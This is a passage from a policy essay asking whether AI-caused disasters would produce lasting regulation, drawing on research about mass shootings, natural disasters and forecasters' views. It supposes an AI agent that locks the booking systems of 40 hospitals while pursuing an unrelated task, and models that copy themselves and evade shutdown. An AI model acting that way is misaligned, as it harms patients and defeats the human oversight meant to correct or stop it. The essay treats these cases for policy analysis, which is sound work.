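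Scholars of regulation often start with the successes too, sometimes for good reasons. The book *Policy Shock* examines how rich democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes, with anything from cosmetic gestures to tighter standards and reorganized agencies. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain in the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, that they chose cases in which some change in regulation typically followed, because they wanted to know how rules change after a crisis. They also mention a few crises that changed nothing, including Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy and perhaps American mass shootings, and a programme that Congress created without a crisis, the American programme against acid rain in 1990.

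The remedy is to collect the shocks first and then see what followed each one. *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin, 2020) uses more than 20,000 gun bills from the 50 American states between 1989 and 2014 to compare the year after a mass shooting with other years in the same state, and with states that had no shooting at the time.

Legislators introduced about 15% more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting, and the increase was larger when the shooting got more press coverage. Per death, mass shootings had dozens of times the effect of ordinary gun murders, which is further evidence that deaths alone don't drive legislation.

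After a shooting, however, the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled where Republicans controlled the legislature. Where Democrats controlled it, there was no significant effect on enacted laws in either direction. The shock gave the party in power an occasion to do what it already favoured, which sometimes meant loosening restrictions. A scenario writer who counted only bills would miss this and might conclude that shootings lead to gun control.

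Voters reacted differently again. *Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf, 2021) found that Republicans lost 1.7 percentage points of the vote in counties where a mass shooting took place. The estimate was similar when Yousaf compared successful shootings with failed ones, a sensible comparison because whether an attack fails depends a lot on luck. This also suggests that near misses moved voters much less than completed attacks did, since otherwise the comparison would have found little difference. That gives some support to Gwern's prediction that people will shrug off near misses in AI. But a loss of 1.7 points in one county seldom changes who controls a state legislature, so a party could lose votes over a shooting and still go on to loosen the law.

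Opposition can also continue after a law passes. UCLA Anderson Review reports that more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states have adopted resolutions opposing enforcement of new gun restrictions. An AI rule that depends on local police or state officials could meet the same resistance.

The widest test, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), covered 85 countries that had graded themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities meant to reduce the damage from natural disasters. It tested whether grades improved more between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 in countries where disasters in the earlier period had been more frequent or more severe than was normal for that country.

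The relationship between disasters and reported policy progress was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. This was true whether the study counted disasters, deaths, people affected or economic losses. About three-quarters of the countries reported progress anyway. Australia had nearly three times its usual number of disaster deaths and Canada had less than half, but both reported almost no change in policy. Chile and Japan both had far more deaths than usual. Chile then reported one of the two largest improvements in the study, while Japan's grades hardly changed.

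These results are less damning than they look. Governments graded their own work, and a flood can show an honest official that last year's grade was too high. If that happened often, real improvements would not show up in the data. A country that has floods every decade may also have made the obvious reforms long ago, whereas governments have made few of the obvious AI reforms. Still, the study is good evidence against assuming that a worse disaster produces better policy.

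Birkland's work helps explain why similar shocks have such different effects. Using congressional testimony, Birkland found that much depended on who was organized to use an event. In the United States, a community of scientists and engineers wanted stricter building standards and pressed for them after each earthquake. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, though they did damage more often. AI has a community like the one for earthquakes, but parts of it work for the companies that a law would restrain.

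A response to one danger can also weaken protection against another. According to Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, which summarizes this research, the government's focus on homeland security after September 2001 drew attention away from natural hazards and eroded the capacity it needed when Hurricane Katrina arrived in 2005. If an AI-aided terrorist attack came first, governments might spend years screening users and pay less attention to what the models do unprompted.

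### How far would a disaster change minds?

Studies of past shocks can't show how people would react to AI in particular. One alternative is to ask them in advance. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues did this in spring 2023 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. Over eight weeks the two groups discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

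One question was about a very large warning shot, in which an AI system causes more than 10,000 deaths, or more than $10 billion of damage, within three days. The median sceptic gave this a 3% chance of happening by 2030. If it did happen, the median sceptic would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.25%, compared with 0.10% if it didn't. The median worried participant would put the risk at 32%, compared with 22%.

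Judging by the medians, the sceptics treated the disaster as somewhat stronger evidence than the worried group did. The sceptics moved from 0.10% to 0.25%, which multiplies the odds by 2.5, while the worried group moved from 22% to 32%, which multiplies them by about 1.7. The sceptics' estimate stayed low because it started so low, so it is too simple to cite their answer, as people often do, as proof that nothing will convince them. The damage threshold is also low enough that a bad software failure, with no hostile AI involved, could cross it.

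Some events that hurt nobody would have raised the sceptics' estimates more. If an organization that tests AI found that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold to 1%. Many sceptics doubted that AI would seek power at all, so a demonstration of power-seeking would answer their objection in a way that ten thousand deaths from a malfunction would not. A scenario in which sceptical experts change their minds should therefore include an event that contradicts their reason for doubt.

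These figures don't predict policy. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same response, because both were "too damn high". Someone can think extinction is very unlikely and still vote for strict rules after 10,000 people have died.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about some policies without assuming a disaster. The worried participants and the sceptics disagreed enormously about extinction, but both groups thought an international pause in AI research was unlikely. The median worried participant gave a 5% chance, and the median sceptic 3%, that governments would enforce a pause of at least six months by 2030. The groups disagreed far more about a much milder rule. The worried group gave an 80% chance that the United States would require testing of AI systems before companies deploy them, and the sceptics gave 10%.

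There are good reasons not to rely heavily on any of this. Participants spent about ten minutes on the warning-shot question. On a related question about two disasters, the second larger than the first, the worried group's median answer was 37% after ten minutes and 17% after an hour. The disasters therefore counted as bad news in the short version of the question and good news in the longer one, perhaps because some participants decided that the disasters would alert people to the danger. Individual answers still ranged from 6% to 90%.

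People also misjudge their own reactions. The worried participants mostly expected new policies to change their estimates very little. But three of them lowered their estimates during the project, one from 60% to 30%, because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' record is another reason for caution. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's later check of an earlier and larger tournament, found that forecasters had underestimated AI progress and that superforecasters had underestimated it most.

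### An example with numbers

A scenario writer can show the assumptions behind a warning-shot plot by assigning a probability to each step from the event to lasting policy. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from a study. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the second covers both noticing the event and attributing it to a cause.

- An event happens in time: 0.6.
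- People notice it and attribute it to AI: 0.5.
- They react in favour of restraint: 0.5.
- A binding rule follows: 0.3.
- The rule lasts: 0.6.

The chance that all five hold is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.027, or slightly under 3%. You can also use the same numbers to work out how likely the story is to end at each earlier point.

| How the story ends | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| No event happens in time | 0.400 |
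| An event happens, but people miss it or blame something else | 0.300 |
| People blame AI, but want more of it, want defences or do nothing | 0.150 |
| People want restraint, but no binding rule follows | 0.105 |
| A binding rule follows and then lapses | 0.018 |
| A binding rule follows and lasts | 0.027 |

The exact answer is unreliable, because two defensible sets of values can give results that differ by a factor of about 80. The more hopeful values 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8 give a product of about 18%, while 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.4 give about 0.2%. Splitting a story into many steps can also make almost anything look unlikely, especially if the writer forgets that success at one step usually makes success at the next more likely. Restraint can come without a warning shot, as the votes against data centres did, so 0.027 is the chance of one route to lasting restraint rather than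 of lasting restraint in general.

Many people expect several warning shots, which seems to make a lasting rule much more likely. Once an event has happened, the chance that it leads to a lasting rule is the product of the remaining links' probabilities, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.045. If five events happen and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to a lasting rule is 1 − (1 − 0.045)⁵, or about 0.21.

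But five events in five years would mostly happen under the same president and Congress and involve the same companies. Suppose that only one political setting in ten is receptive, and that each event has a 0.45 chance of producing a lasting rule in that setting and no chance in the other nine. The average chance per event is 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045. If all five events happen in the same setting, the chance that at least one produces a lasting rule is 0.1 × (1 − 0.55⁵), or about 0.095. That is less than half the 0.21 chance if the events were independent.

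The difference arises because a shared political setting bunches the successes together. Five events produce an average of 0.225 lasting rules under either assumption. If outcomes are independent, those rules are spread thinly over many possible futures. If outcomes depend on a shared political setting, one future in ten gets two or three rules and the other nine get none, because politics blocks every rule there however many events occur. Ten events would therefore raise the chance of at least one lasting rule to 0.37 if outcomes are independent, but leave it at 0.10 if they depend on the shared setting.

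An early failure then lowers the chance that later events succeed. If the first event leads to nothing, the chance that the setting is receptive falls from 10% to about 5.8%, and the next event's chance of success falls from 4.5% to 2.6%. If the events were independent, the next event's chance would have stayed at 4.5%.

Politics changes, and events can help to change it. Birkland later described policy learning that builds on experience from several disasters, much as Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested for American regulators and AI. An election between the second event and the third could also turn a hostile setting into a receptive one. If settings change often, the answer moves back towards 0.21, and if each failure makes success more likely the next time, it could go higher. A writer who wants the fifth warning shot to work after four have failed should say what changed in between.

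### Preparing a proposal in advance

In the example, the link to a binding rule is the weakest and the one advocates can do most about. If a prepared proposal raised its probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance of a lasting rule would double to 0.054. The drug laws suggest that preparation matters about this much, though nobody has measured it for AI. Gun-control campaigners seem to have reached the same conclusion. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected them, unlike earlier campaigners, to be "well-informed and ready to promote specific policies" whenever the issue made news.

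Preparing a policy means writing the legal text, finding sponsors in both parties, estimating the cost and training the people who would carry out inspections. Doing this early leaves time to find mistakes, such as a definition that would also ban safety research. Any side can prepare, however. Companies can have a bill ready to speed up the licensing of data centres, and after a military shock that bill might pass instead.

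The moral objection is that planning for a disaster can turn into hoping for one. A campaigner who has spent three years on a bill that could pass only after a catastrophe has a reason to welcome bad news. The campaigner may first be disappointed when an incident turns out to be minor, then exaggerate it, and finally see little point in measures that would have prevented it. The list of criteria that counts a warning shot as weaker when people respond with better defences comes uncomfortably close to hoping for disaster, since better defences would save lives.

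Defenders of preparation can fairly answer that a fire brigade prepares for fires without wanting them. The comparison is incomplete, because a fire brigade has its budget whether or not a house burns down, while a campaigner's bill may never pass without a disaster. A more useful test is whether the people preparing also support steps that make the disaster less likely, such as better containment of models under test, even if those steps would prevent the event that might get their bill passed.

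Hoping for a disaster is also a poor strategy, even for people who want restraint. With the illustrative numbers, an event that has already happened leads to lasting restraint less than one time in 20, but it hurts people every time. It could just as easily speed up AI development. The acid rain programme suggests that it is better to write a proposal that could pass in an ordinary year and keep trying to pass it.

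### Writing the reaction into the story

A scenario writer should write the event and the reaction separately. Suppose that on 9 May 2028 an AI agent belonging to an American company locks the booking systems of 40 hospitals in Ohio for two days while trying to finish an unrelated task. The writer can describe what the agent did, who was harmed and what the logs contain, then show that description to someone who doesn't know the rest of the scenario. If that reader can tell how the country will react, the writer has probably built the reaction into the event.

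From there the story needs at least three continuations. In a restraint branch, the hospitals sue and Congress takes up a licensing bill. In an acceleration branch, officials say that a Chinese agent could have done the same on purpose, and the hospitals buy AI systems to guard their networks. In an indifference branch, the company apologizes and fixes the fault, and by June the newspapers are covering the election. Each branch needs its own causes and a probability. Indifference is the easiest branch to leave out because it makes a dull story, but in the example above the public misses or misattributes half of all events.

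"Congress acts" is too vague for the restraint branch. The writer should name the bill, its sponsors, the committee it has to get through and the agency that would enforce it, and say which party controls each chamber. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act is a natural choice if it is still before Congress when the branch takes place. If no existing bill fits, the writer should leave time in the story for people to draft one. The writer should also ask who would refuse to enforce the law and what the sponsors would trade away to get it passed.

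Finally, the writer has to check that the dates work. If Congress took about eight months, as it did after the first elixir deaths, the vote would fall around 9 January 2029, six days after the sitting Congress ended and its bills lapsed. If it took 12 weeks, as in 1962, the law would pass on about 1 August 2028. With the 18-month delay found in most of the SAFE AI Act, that law would take effect in February 2030, 21 months after the event. If the length of the tasks that AI agents in the story can handle doubles every four months, it would by then be more than 30 times what it was in May 2028, and the writer has to decide whether a law written for the hospital agent still covers the newer agents.
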